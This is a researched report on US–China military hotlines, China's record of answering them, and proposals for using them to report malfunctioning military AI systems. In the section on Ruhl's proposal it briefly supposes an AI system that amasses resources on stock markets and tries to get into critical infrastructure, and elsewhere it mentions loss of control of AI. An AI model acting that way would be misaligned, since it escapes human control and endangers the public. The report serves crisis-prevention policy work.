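# US–China military hotlines and their use for AI incidents

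## The military channels and what the 2023 Woodside summit restored

Military hotlines are lines and procedures that let rival armed forces reach each other quickly when an accident or a misread move might lead to fighting. The United States and China have set up several since 1998. China cut off some of them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. In November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and agreed to restore them. They also agreed that their governments should talk about artificial intelligence. Researchers have since proposed that the two militaries use the restored channels to tell each other when an AI system has gone wrong.

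*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) describes an example of such an incident. The US military intends to deploy thousands of autonomous systems. If one malfunctions in the South China Sea or loses contact with its swarm, the US military would want the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to know that the craft's behavior is unintended. The crew of a nearby Chinese ship may be unable to tell whether the craft is faulty or on a mission. Before the crew acts, the message has to reach a Chinese officer who can tell them to hold off.

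Not everyone would call this an AI incident. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh define the term as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property seriously enough to require an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. One stray craft probably wouldn't meet their definition until it hit something or somebody shot at it. Ruhl gives no formal definition but treats the stray craft as reason enough to call. A broader definition that includes events that only threaten serious harm is more useful for military channels, because a warning does the most good before anyone is hurt.

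### The five channels

The Defense Telephone Link (DTL) is a secure line between the US Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense, for calls between their most senior officials and officers. Washington had wanted it for years. Patterson, in *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*, recounts that the talks picked up after President George W. Bush raised the matter with President Hu Jintao in September 2007. Officials signed the agreement in Shanghai on 29 February 2008, and it entered into force the same day, according to the U.S. State Department's *Treaty actions reported for the month of February 2008* (2008). Chinese officials said the line was for instant contact, especially in emergencies, according to Xinhua's *China, US agree on military hotline* (2008). Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first call in April 2008, to congratulate General Liang Guanglie on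 becoming defence minister, as *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (2008) records. The two sides added video in 2015. The presidents have a separate line, the Beijing–Washington hotline, which dates from 1998.

Calls between theater commanders take place at a lower level. A theater commander commands all of a country's forces in one region, so these calls connect the two officers whose ships and aircraft meet. In the South China Sea, they are the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, in Hawaii, and the head of the PLA's Southern Theater Command. China cancelled these calls in August 2022.

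US Defense Secretary William Cohen and General Chi Haotian, the Chinese defence minister, signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) in Beijing on 19 January 1998. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998) provides for annual meetings of two or three days, which the two countries take turns hosting. An admiral or general leads each delegation. Typical topics are search and rescue, the rules of navigation and how ships should communicate when they encounter each other. Either side can also ask, through its defence attaché, for a special meeting about a particular concern at sea, but the other side has to agree to hold it.

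Two memoranda of 2014 built on this. The National Interest's *MOUs* traces them to an encounter that year involving a US Navy P-8 patrol aircraft, which ended without casualties but pushed Washington to secure a signed agreement before a November summit. One memorandum sets rules of behaviour for encounters in the air and at sea. In September 2015 the two sides added rules for encounters between aircraft, in a supplement that the USC U.S.-China Institute has published. The other memorandum concerns notification of major military activities and is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lowers the risk of one side misreading the other. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities Confidence-Building Measures Mechanism* (2014) is voluntary throughout, and either side can end it by written notice. Its two original annexes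 cover briefings on new defence policy and invitations to observe exercises. Accidents are covered by a further annex of 2015 on notifying each other of a military crisis, which also sets out how the DTL should work during a crisis.

Officials review all this at the Defense Policy Coordination Talks (DPCT). Sung, Tsering and colleagues describe them in *Biden and Xi at APEC* as agenda-setting meetings at the level of a US deputy assistant secretary of defense. The talks were running by 2014. Under that year's notification memorandum, colonels or civilians of similar rank should meet just before each round to review the past year's notifications and give the DPCT a joint report. The 2015 annex added DTL calls to the same agenda, including the circumstances of every call either side had proposed.

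The crisis communications working group is the newest of the five. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, date it to 2020, after quarrels over COVID-19, the expulsion of American journalists from China and the closure of China's consulate in Houston. Its members are working-level officials who discuss how the two militaries should communicate in a crisis. When the group met in Washington in November 2026, Cynthia Carras, principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia at what is now the Department of War, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, a deputy bureau director in the PLA's office for international cooperation, led the Chinese side, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The American account calls the meetings annual, and Xinhua's *国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026) counts this one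 as the fourth.

Of the five channels, only the DTL and the theater commanders' calls could carry an urgent warning about a stray craft. The rest are meetings, where officials might agree beforehand on how to give such a warning or review one months later.

### What China cancelled and what came back

On 5 August 2022, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its response to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). The first three measures cancelled the theater commanders' talk, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks (DPCT) and the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) meetings. A few days later, defence ministry spokesman Senior Colonel Wu Qian defended these cancellations as "fully reasonable, appropriate and moderate", China Daily reported.

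The DTL is not among the three dialogues that China listed as cancelled. Some accounts describe a broader suspension. Baldor (2023), for example, wrote in *Biden meets with China's President Xi Jinping at APEC meeting* that Beijing had suspended all military contacts. Karson and Koh's account is closer to China's list. They write that China never formally suspended the DTL but made it effectively unusable by cancelling the dialogues around it.

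According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders welcomed the resumption of "high-level military-to-military communication", the Defense Policy Coordination Talks and the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement meetings. Both sides were also resuming telephone conversations between theater commanders. The readout therefore covers every military channel that China announced it was cancelling in 2022. It does not mention the Defense Telephone Link or the crisis communications working group.

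The omission may mean little, because "high-level" communication is broad enough to include a DTL call between defence chiefs. Baldor wrote that a senior US official told reporters after the summit that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin could now meet his Chinese counterpart, once China had named a replacement for Li Shangfu, whom it had removed. Still, the readout describes restored contact between officials and doesn't mention the line itself, how fast either side should answer it, or whether either side has to.

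It also contains no promise not to cancel the same meetings again. Sung and colleagues hoped that Woodside had institutionalised the exchanges and might end tit-for-tat cancellations. Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023) were more sceptical in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*. They pointed out that none of the channels was new and that Beijing habitually withheld defence contacts to show displeasure, then offered them back as a concession. The terms of the readout better support the sceptical view.

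The American text addresses AI in a separate sentence, which says the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve AI safety "through U.S.-China government talks". The Chinese statement was vaguer, as Huang and colleagues noted, and listed AI among subjects on which the governments should cooperate, such as counter-narcotics. Despite speculation before the summit, no deal to restrict AI in nuclear weapons systems emerged. The American text does not connect the AI talks to the military channels, so anyone who wanted to use the Defense Telephone Link (DTL) for an AI incident would have to rely on the general rules for DTL calls.

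### The steps of a DTL call

A DTL call has to be arranged in advance. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* divides the process into four stages: notification, agreement to talk, scheduling, and the conversation. The 2015 annex, which the USC U.S.-China Institute has also published, describes the process in more detail.

Suppose the Pentagon wanted to explain the stray craft. An office under the defense secretary would send a written proposal to its counterpart in the Chinese defence ministry. The proposal should state

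- its own date, and whether the call is to be by voice, video or a non-secure line;
- the name and title of the caller, and of the person the caller wants to reach;
- the reason for the call;
- a date and time, with an alternative.

The Chinese side should reply in writing, yes or no, within 24 hours. If the person the Americans asked for is unavailable, either side may suggest somebody else, of lower rank if necessary. The two offices then settle a time, and the conversation should preferably happen within 48 hours of the first proposal. If the DTL is out of order, they should consider using an ordinary telephone line.

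The second stage is the weak one. David Sedney, who negotiated the 2008 agreement for the Pentagon, told the Associated Press that when Americans called about anything sensitive, the Chinese staff would promise to get back to them once their leaders were ready to talk, and "nothing would happen" (*U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*, Fortune, 2023).

Many descriptions of the DTL mention 48 hours, but they differ on what the figure means. According to the Fortune article, the other side has 48 hours to respond, though nothing stops top officials from talking at once. Karson and Koh describe it as the notice a caller must give. The Jamestown Foundation describes a 48-hour response window at every stage, and applies it to the presidents' line and nearly all of China's other hotlines, except the brigade and battalion lines on the Indian border.

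The text of the 2008 agreement should settle who must give notice, but China's defence ministry did not disclose its details at the signing. The best available source is the 2015 annex, which restates the rule as part of the consensus reached in 2008: "the side proposing the call should provide 48-hours advance notice". Karson and Koh are therefore right that the caller must give notice. The side receiving the request has 24 hours to answer. The annex covers only the DTL, so it does not support applying the rule to the presidents' line.

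It also makes an exception that most accounts leave out: "During a crisis, a call may be requested without advance notice." The 48-hour notice rule is for routine calls, so the exception matters more for warning about an AI incident.

Even in a crisis, a call may not be immediate. The annex waives the notice but still requires a written request, and it sets no shorter deadline for the reply, which may be a refusal. The whole arrangement is voluntary. Somebody also has to decide that there is a crisis. A collision would presumably qualify, but it is much less clear whether a craft that has been drifting for an hour would, even though a warning would be most useful then.

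### Who is at the other end

Even a call that goes through may not reach someone who can act on it. The US defense secretary is directly below the president in the chain of command. The PLA answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, where China's defense minister traditionally had a seat, but the current minister, Admiral Dong Jun, does not. Defense One's *Did China just demote its defense ministry?* (2024) reported that a party meeting that summer had passed him over for both the commission and the rank of State Councilor. The Jamestown Foundation describes his job as largely military diplomacy, with no real decision-making power.

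Dong was still minister in September 2026, when he received foreign defence chiefs in Beijing, according to Xinhua's *China's defense minister calls for joint efforts to safeguard peace, stability* (2026). By July, corruption investigations had reduced the commission from seven members to two active ones, its chairman, Xi, and the vice chair, Zhang Shengmin, NPR's *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026) reported. The commission still had only one general at the end of October, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026), which leaves no seat for Dong. NPR expected a new commission in the autumn of 2027. For now, Dong must pass any message from the American defence secretary up to his superiors.

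Theater commanders are better placed to act on a warning because they command the ships, but no standing line connects them. The White House readout refers only to "telephone conversations". The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PRC actions in response to Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan* (2022), a US Air Force translation, likewise says that China cancelled a phone call between theater leaders. Huang and colleagues wrote of "direct telephone links between operational commanders", which suggests something more permanent than either government described. The Jamestown Foundation found no record of a Chinese hotline at this level with any country, and noted that Hu Bo, a maritime strategist at Peking University, had proposed creating one with the United States. Without a hotline, the two commanders have to arrange each conversation. Admiral Samuel Paparo of Indo-Pacific Command and General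 Wu Yanan of the Southern Theater Command held one in September 2024, ten months after Woodside.

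## How often the channels have been used, before and after 2023

The rules of the Defense Telephone Link (DTL) allow urgent calls, but China has rarely taken one. Freeman and McFarland reviewed six crises since 1999 and found one clear success for the line, in 2020. Morris and Marcrum (2022), in *Another “Hotline” with China Isn’t the Answer*, examined two of the same cases and were just as pessimistic.

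| Year | Crisis | Who tried to reach China, and how | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The United States accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade | President Bill Clinton phoned President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refused the call for several days, and China suspended military contacts |
| 2001 | A US Navy EP-3 intelligence aircraft and a Chinese J-8 fighter collided | The US ambassador phoned the foreign ministry; nobody used the presidents' line | No answer for 12 or 24 hours |
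| 2016 | A Chinese ship seized a US underwater drone | The Americans radioed the ship; they apparently did not use the DTL | The ship acknowledged the messages, then ignored them |
| 2020 | Beijing feared that President Donald Trump would provoke a clash before the US election | General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the DTL | Milley reached his Chinese counterpart and reassured him |
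| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan | Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and Milley both tried to call | Neither could reach his counterpart |
| 2023 | A US Air Force fighter shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon | Austin used the DTL | Defence minister Wei Fenghe refused the call |

Sources disagree about how long China took to answer US calls in 2001. According to Freeman and McFarland, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher. Morris and Marcrum write that China answered no calls for 24 hours, and they quote John Keefe, who worked at the embassy, calling it "the day of phone calls not returned". The two figures may start from different calls. Even a 12-hour delay would be far too long for a warning about a drone drifting toward a Chinese ship.

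The table gives less evidence about the DTL than it seems to. The line opened in 2008, after the first two cases. In 2016 the Americans apparently never tried it, and Freeman and McFarland don't say which line Austin and Milley used in 2022. That leaves two crises in which an American definitely tried the DTL, and China took one of those calls and refused the other.

Morris and Marcrum wrote in July 2022 that the two sides used the DTL regularly, but only for routine business. "Only" is too strong, because Milley's call should surely count as crisis use.

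Haenle (2021), in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore*, argues that people who cite only the channels' failures ignore many incidents that the two militaries defused before they made headlines. He gives an example from 2009, when he was on the National Security Council staff. Chinese fishing vessels harassed the USNS *Impeccable*, a US Navy ship, and direct dialogue with the Chinese military helped to settle the matter. He doesn't say which channel was used.

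### Why Beijing stays silent

Many Chinese analysts think a hotline makes American patrols more likely, because US commanders who know they can phone Beijing after a collision can fly and sail closer to China at less risk. Freeman and McFarland compare this to giving "seatbelts" to "speeders". Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, cited by the Jamestown Foundation, says Chinese leaders fear that effective hotlines would encourage close-range American surveillance. In 2021, China's defence ministry spokesperson, Tan Kefei, made a similar complaint, saying Washington shouldn't claim to want a hotline while it kept adding forces in the region. Some of the Chinese experts Haenle spoke to that year saw any contact that reduced uncertainty as a loss, because uncertainty helps to deter American ships and aircraft.

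Silence can also be a bargaining tool. Wang Xue of Nanjing University writes that China "deliberately refuses calls and delays communication to demonstrate resolve", and argues that the pressure helps prevent accidental escalation. American officials usually assume that an unanswered call makes escalation more likely. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a text on PLA doctrine quoted by Morris and Marcrum, recommends shows of force and, if deterrence fails, a small battle to stop a larger one. It also advises officers to plan the channel, timing and extent of any disclosure in a crisis. An officer who follows this advice has good reason not to answer the phone until the leadership has chosen its position.

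The officer often has no choice, because, as Morris and Marcrum explain, PLA leaders can speak to a foreign military in a crisis only after Communist Party leaders have approved what they will say. Freeman and McFarland add that junior officials who talked to a foreign government directly could face accusations of foreign influence. Party leaders may take days to agree on a response. This explains a delay like the one in 2001 better than it explains the refusal in 2023, when China's defence ministry gave as a reason that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

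Hu Bo, a strategist at Peking University, attributes China's reluctance to talk to the balance of power. American expectations come largely from the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times. Hu argues that those two were military equals, whereas China is weaker than the United States and cannot risk being as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University similarly argues that Beijing puts building a nuclear force that could retaliate, and keeping it secret, ahead of reassuring its rival. But Haenle found in 2021 that as PLA generals grew more confident that their missiles could destroy American ships and aircraft, they put even more weight on deterrence and less on dialogue. If weakness were the main reason for China's reluctance, it should become more willing to talk as it gets stronger.

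Other scholars doubt that hotlines address the underlying problem. Hu Yumin and Ma Yingjie of the PLA's National Defense University write that such measures cannot guarantee a timely solution or resolve the "deeper or more fundamental contradictions" between the two countries. Freeman and McFarland describe the official version of this view, in which instability comes from Washington's refusal to accept China's political system and respect its core interests, so a hotline would not remove the cause.

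Beijing still negotiates new channels. The talks that produced the presidents' line began after the 1996 confrontation in the Taiwan Strait, and Freeman and McFarland find that China has regularly agreed to such talks after a crisis. China treats them as a way to repair relations, so Americans who take a signed agreement as a promise to answer the phone are likely to be disappointed.

Chinese experts do not oppose hotlines in general. Hu Bo wants one between theater commanders, even though he also writes that great powers use crisis management to constrain their rivals and protect their own freedom of action. Liu Mei, a Chinese scholar, has proposed a line between the two coast guards. Local Chinese and Indian commanders already have at least six hotlines along their disputed border. China has also agreed to a naval hotline with Vietnam, but has ignored calls from the Philippines on an existing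 line. The Jamestown Foundation attributes the difference to politics, because China had good relations with Vietnam at the time but not with the Philippines.

### Does Beijing answer when it fears an attack?

The Jamestown Foundation concludes that Beijing answers when its leaders see an immediate threat of escalation and stays silent when they don't. Freeman and McFarland's comparison of 2020 and 2023 supports this. In 2020 China thought that American military action might be imminent, and it welcomed Milley's call. In 2023 the Americans had already shot the balloon down, Beijing had little reason to expect an attack, and Wei refused to talk.

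The two calls differed in other ways, though. Beijing wanted the assurance Milley offered, that no attack was coming. People in Track-2 dialogues, the unofficial talks between experts and former officials, had already told the Pentagon that the Chinese were worried, so Milley was responding to a known concern. Austin was calling after the United States had destroyed a Chinese aircraft, and refusing the call let Beijing show its anger without giving up much. The bargaining explanation fits the 2023 refusal as well as the absence of fear does.

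Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan is harder to explain. By Freeman and McFarland's account, US officials saw a confrontation coming, yet Austin and Milley could not get through. Chinese leaders may have been less worried than the Americans that week, but if the only evidence for this is that they didn't answer, the argument is circular.

The claim is plausible, but very little evidence supports it. If it is right, reporting a malfunction early would be difficult, because Beijing would be more likely to take the call once it suspected an attack than while the craft merely looked odd.

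### Ministers and commanders since Woodside

It took five months for the defence chiefs to speak, which they did in mid-April 2024 (Robertson, 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*). Austin and Dong Jun then met in Singapore on 31 May (Teng and Abbugao, 2024). In November 2024 Dong declined another meeting, the first such breakdown in a year according to Robertson (2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*).

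The next recorded conversation between the two ministers came in September 2025, when Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, held a secure video call with Dong, according to *From Pandemic to Purges* (2026), a survey of China's military diplomacy. The two then met in Malaysia on 31 October. Hegseth announced afterwards that they had agreed to create direct channels between the two militaries to prevent and calm disputes, according to The Watch's *U.S., China seek direct military communications to ‘deconflict and de-escalate’* (2025). Geo News' *US seeks to reboot military channels with China after Trump-Xi meet* reported that Beijing instead emphasized the need for policy-level dialogue to build trust. This position is close to the argument that hotlines don't address the real problem. Freeman and McFarland called Hegseth's announcement a ritual and expected little to come of it.

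Accounts vary of the next contact, during Trump's visit to China in May 2026. China's defence ministry confirmed that the ministers had exchanged views on military ties, according to Jiang's *Chinese, US defense chiefs discuss military ties during Trump visit* (2026). The Star's *Will US defence strategy architect Colby pave the way for Hegseth’s China visit?* (2026) described Hegseth "briefly interacting" with Dong at a state banquet. Counting the banquet, there have been five known contacts between the ministers since Woodside, and one refusal.

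Theater commanders have spoken less often. Admiral Samuel Paparo and General Wu Yanan spoke by video call in September 2024, and both militaries announced the call. Later that month Wu travelled to Hawaii for a conference of defence chiefs and met Paparo in person, which China's defence ministry confirmed. Wong reported that this was the first time the PLA had sent its South China Sea commander to the United States since the break in 2022. The Watch's list of military contacts, published 14 months after the call, includes no second call between theater commanders.

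None of these contacts was a crisis call. The ministers and commanders met at conferences and summits, or spoke at prearranged times while relations were improving. The Watch, a publication for US military readers, cites Politico's judgment that the talks of 2024 and 2025 had not produced a reliable crisis link at any level. The Watch also says direct talks had not restarted, but its own list of meetings contradicts this.

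### The scheduled meetings

The regular meetings have fared better. Officials held the Defense Policy Coordination Talks (DPCT) in Beijing in September 2024 and in Washington on 15–16 December 2025. The Washington round was the nineteenth, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025). Alvaro Smith, the American official in charge of China policy, told Major General Ye Jiang that the United States wanted a wider range of military contacts, including some for de-escalation.

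The US and China met under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) in Shanghai in April 2025 and in Hawaii on 18–20 November 2025. China's defence ministry said the Hawaii meetings were meant to improve communication between front-line troops, according to China Daily's *China says Hawaii meetings add positivity to military relations with US* (2025). They met again in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed safety at sea and in the air, reviewed how each had followed the 2014 rules for encounters, and exchanged ideas for next year's topics.

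The crisis communications working group has met four times in about six years, although the United States describes it as an annual meeting. Morris and Marcrum date the first session to October 2020, and the fourth took place in Washington on 2–3 November 2026. Officials at the fourth session discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to the Department of War's account, as relayed by Newsroom America. Chen Xi, a spokesperson for China's defence ministry, said they had discussed carrying out what the two presidents had agreed and avoiding miscalculation (Global Times, 2026).

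AI isn't mentioned in any public account of these meetings: the US readout of the December 2025 talks, either side's account of the November 2026 working group, or China's account of the maritime session that followed. These statements are a few paragraphs long, so officials may have discussed AI and left it out. Chen's reference to what the presidents had agreed could include AI, since their September summit produced a promise of a separate channel for AI incidents. But nothing published shows that officers have discussed how they would report a malfunctioning AI system over the DTL.

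The presidents, however, have discussed military AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That understanding covers how to use the technology but doesn't specify whom an officer should call when it fails.

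### The promised memorandum

Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, officials were discussing ways to improve the military channels, according to The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties when Xi visits Washington* (2026). After the visit, the US and Chinese militaries agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", Xinhua's *Urgent: Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) reported. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) noted that China's one-page statement gave few details. It isn't clear whether the memorandum would shorten the time for answering a call, create a line between theater commanders, or mostly restate the 2015 rules.

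By mid-November the negotiations were moving slowly. The Russian magazine *Profil*, relaying a South China Morning Post story based on unnamed sources, blamed disagreements within the US administration and said the two sides were aiming to finish in time for the Shenzhen summit on 19 November. If the report about the disagreements is correct, Chinese reluctance was not the only obstacle.

The memorandum still appears to be unsigned. Neither side's account of the working group mentions a signing, nor does the Chinese account of the maritime session, which ended the day after the presidents met. The two sides should have more opportunities to sign it. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues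 with U.S.* (2026) also mentions reports that Hegseth and the Indo-Pacific commander might soon visit China, but Chen did not confirm either visit.

### What secrecy hides

Outsiders can't work out how often China answers the DTL, because neither government publishes a log of calls. Even the claim that nobody used it in 2016 is an inference. Freeman and McFarland say only that this appears to be the case, as do Morris and Marcrum. The public record probably makes the line look worse than it is, because American officials can blame Beijing by publicising a refusal, while neither side gains much by announcing that a call ended a dangerous encounter. The record could also omit failures, such as requests that China turned down without the Pentagon complaining.

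The two governments should know how often the channels have been used, because officials are meant to review all proposed calls at the Defense Policy Coordination Talks (DPCT). The American readout of the December 2025 round doesn't give the number of calls.

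## Proposals to report military AI incidents through these channels

So far, the detailed proposals for reporting a faulty military AI system to the other side have come from researchers and former officials, most of them American. They disagree about which line to use and who should run it, and most say more about when to send a warning than about what the receiving officer should do.

### An AI version of the Cold War hotline

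In June 2024 Ruhl, a researcher at the philanthropic organisation Founders Pledge, proposed an "AI hotline" for military and civilian systems. It could be a new line, or the two governments could explicitly agree to discuss AI incidents on the Defense Telephone Link (DTL) and the Beijing–Washington hotline.

His models are two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington relied on a messenger to carry its telegrams to a Western Union office. The two governments agreed on a direct line in 1963, and their leaders used it in later crises, including the Six Day War. Under the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, each side would use the line to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and would also warn the other of planned missile launches.

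Ruhl wants the United States and China to sign an equivalent for AI, covering two kinds of message. The first reports an accident, such as the stray craft in the South China Sea. Ruhl doesn't say what PLA officers should do when they receive that report, but presumably they would tell nearby ships to keep clear and hold their fire. The second gives advance notice that one side is about to start a major AI training run or deploy a new AI-enabled military system. Ruhl also imagines a civilian emergency, in which China learns that an AI system built in a third country is amassing resources on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China would call Washington, and the two might have only minutes to act together.

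The 1971 model suits accident reports better than advance notices. A missile launch shows up on the other side's sensors anyway, so announcing it reveals little. A training run or new software in a drone is much easier to hide, so announcing either might tell a rival something new. The two sides could agree on accident reports first and advance notices later.

### Rules for craft without crews

A second proposal, the "international autonomous incidents agreement", is modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres by warships and set up regular consultations between the two navies. Ruhl credits the AI version to the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), which advised the US Congress and president. The commission suggested it in 2021 in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, but it was citing a paper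 by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2021), published that January. Horowitz and Scharre in turn pointed to Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of the PLA, who in February 2020 had called for US–China confidence-building measures that included military AI, using the 1972 agreement as his example.

The commission's version sets rules of behaviour for American, Russian and Chinese autonomous systems. Horowitz and Scharre's version also includes notice of deployments in disputed areas, consultations between the militaries and possibly a hotline for responding to incidents in real time. They suggested examining all of these measures but did not recommend them. Under their plan, a navy that sees an unfamiliar craft could ask the owner about it without waiting for the owner to send the first message. This matters because an owner who has lost contact with a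 craft may not know what it is doing.

According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, a fund Ruhl manages then gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether such an agreement was feasible. The field was so small that, after a workshop for the project, one participant guessed people had spent more hours on such measures that day than in all the time before. The resulting study is Tom Shugart's *Autonomy and International Stability* (CNAS, 2024).

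Existing agreements have a gap in their coverage of uncrewed craft. In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of a US drone over the Black Sea, then struck it. Shugart (2024) points out in *Uncrewed but Confident* that these manoeuvres would have broken the US–Russian Incidents at Sea agreement if the US aircraft had carried a crew.

He proposes closing the gap in stages. The United States and its allies would first announce rules for their own craft. The United States would then negotiate a few minimal measures with China through the existing maritime talks. Later the two sides could add radio frequencies on which crewed and uncrewed craft can communicate, and a promise not to blind each other's navigation sensors. The study also recommends standard signals for uncrewed craft and a way to show that operators have lost control of one.

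Under the international collision regulations, a ship that cannot manoeuvre properly shows two red lights at night or two black balls by day, and most other vessels have to keep out of its way. If a drone could broadcast a similar signal, it would warn the Chinese crew directly, without a call to Beijing.

The crew would still have to believe the signal. Horowitz and Scharre warn that markings on autonomous craft are useful only if militaries have strong reasons to use them truthfully, and a commander who wanted to send a drone somewhere provocative could have it signal falsely that it was out of control. Some faults would also produce no signal. A craft can detect that it has lost its radio link, but if its software mistakes a fishing boat for a missile boat, it has no indication of the error.

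Shugart expects the rules to work better in normal times than in a full crisis. Either side could exempt its craft from nearly all of them at any moment, and might want to, because using or shooting down a drone lets a government show resolve without risking a crew. The 1972 agreement reduced collisions between the American and Soviet navies, but Soviet warships were still bumping American ships in the 1980s. Experts in a tabletop exercise run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution nonetheless concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refuses them, or accepts and then ignores them, Breaking Defense reported.

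### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a Track-2 dialogue on AI and security since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Melanie Sisson and Colin Kahl from the American delegation and Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian from the Chinese delegation wrote a paper on military AI crises. Sisson sets out a framework and the other three respond to it separately, so the paper is not an agreed statement. Tsinghua posted Xiao's response in November 2025.

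Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* divides a crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis can begin with a technical failure or with a government's decision to use a system in a dangerous way. The other government sees only what the system does and the damage that follows, and has to respond without knowing which of the two caused it. A message from the government that owns the system would be most useful between the action and the response.

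Most of the practical measures come from Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon. He suggests a shared classification of failures and incidents, and standard communication procedures for when an AI-enabled platform causes "unintended effects". This trigger comes later than Ruhl's, since a drifting craft may not have affected anything yet. Kahl also wants each side to announce peacetime exercises involving drone swarms and report afterwards on what it learned about safety. He doesn't specify which hotline to use for these measures.

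He also addresses the newer problem that AI can imitate a voice or forge a message. He proposes that the two governments promise not to fake each other's communications and agree on how to verify text and voice. Without such checks, a Chinese officer who received an unexpected call about a malfunction would have another reason to wait.

Sun wants crisis channels to include technical means of telling a real failure from a deliberate attack. He also proposes detailed logs of AI errors, notice before deployments, reports after operations and joint crisis simulations. Logs might help convince the Chinese crew that a drone was out of control. But the Pentagon would be reluctant to show the PLA how its drones fail, and Kahl himself warns that the openness needed to build confidence can expose weaknesses and help spies.

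Xiao asks both governments to keep official channels open even in a crisis, but says that rebuilding basic trust is the only viable way forward. Sun also doubts that technical measures can bring stability without political trust. Shugart also noticed that in arms control, China tends to want trust before it accepts verification, while Western governments use verification to create trust. If Beijing insists on trust first, the reporting arrangements will have to wait until trust is rebuilt, although they would be most useful while it is low.

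Other unofficial work is less specific about channels. An essay on China-US Focus calls for dialogue and coordination to prevent a loss of control over military AI. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe discussing the loss of control of AI with Chinese counterparts on a trip to China about two weeks before the May 2026 summit.

### Civilian agencies or the military?

Two 2026 texts from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, differ on who should handle AI incidents. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh propose a dedicated channel in civilian agencies. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Sarah Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing dialogue based on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) and would reserve the military channels for incidents involving military AI in the physical world.

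| | Karson and Koh | Godek and Elmgren |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A voluntary channel for urgent notices | Regular meetings of a coordinating group and subgroups |
| Who takes part | For example, the State Department and China's foreign ministry, each with a technical agency | Officials, technical and cybersecurity experts and industry, in military and non-military subgroups |
| What triggers a message | Malfunction, loss of control, theft or misuse by non-state actors; clearly hostile acts by a state go elsewhere | The dialogue would set the notification procedures |
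| What it contains | Technical facts about the incident, without blame or intelligence | The dialogue would develop shared definitions of risks and incidents |
| What the receiver does | Passes it to technical staff, who judge how serious it is | Consults the other side and reviews the incident afterwards |
| Route for a stray military craft | The civilian channel, if the incident is serious enough | The DTL, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks (DPCT) and the MMCA, adapted for AI |

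Karson and Koh complain that the existing lines are slow, with 48 hours' notice needed for a routine DTL call, and have no AI experts at either end. They also complain that neither government has agreed procedures for AI incidents and that China stops using the lines when relations worsen.

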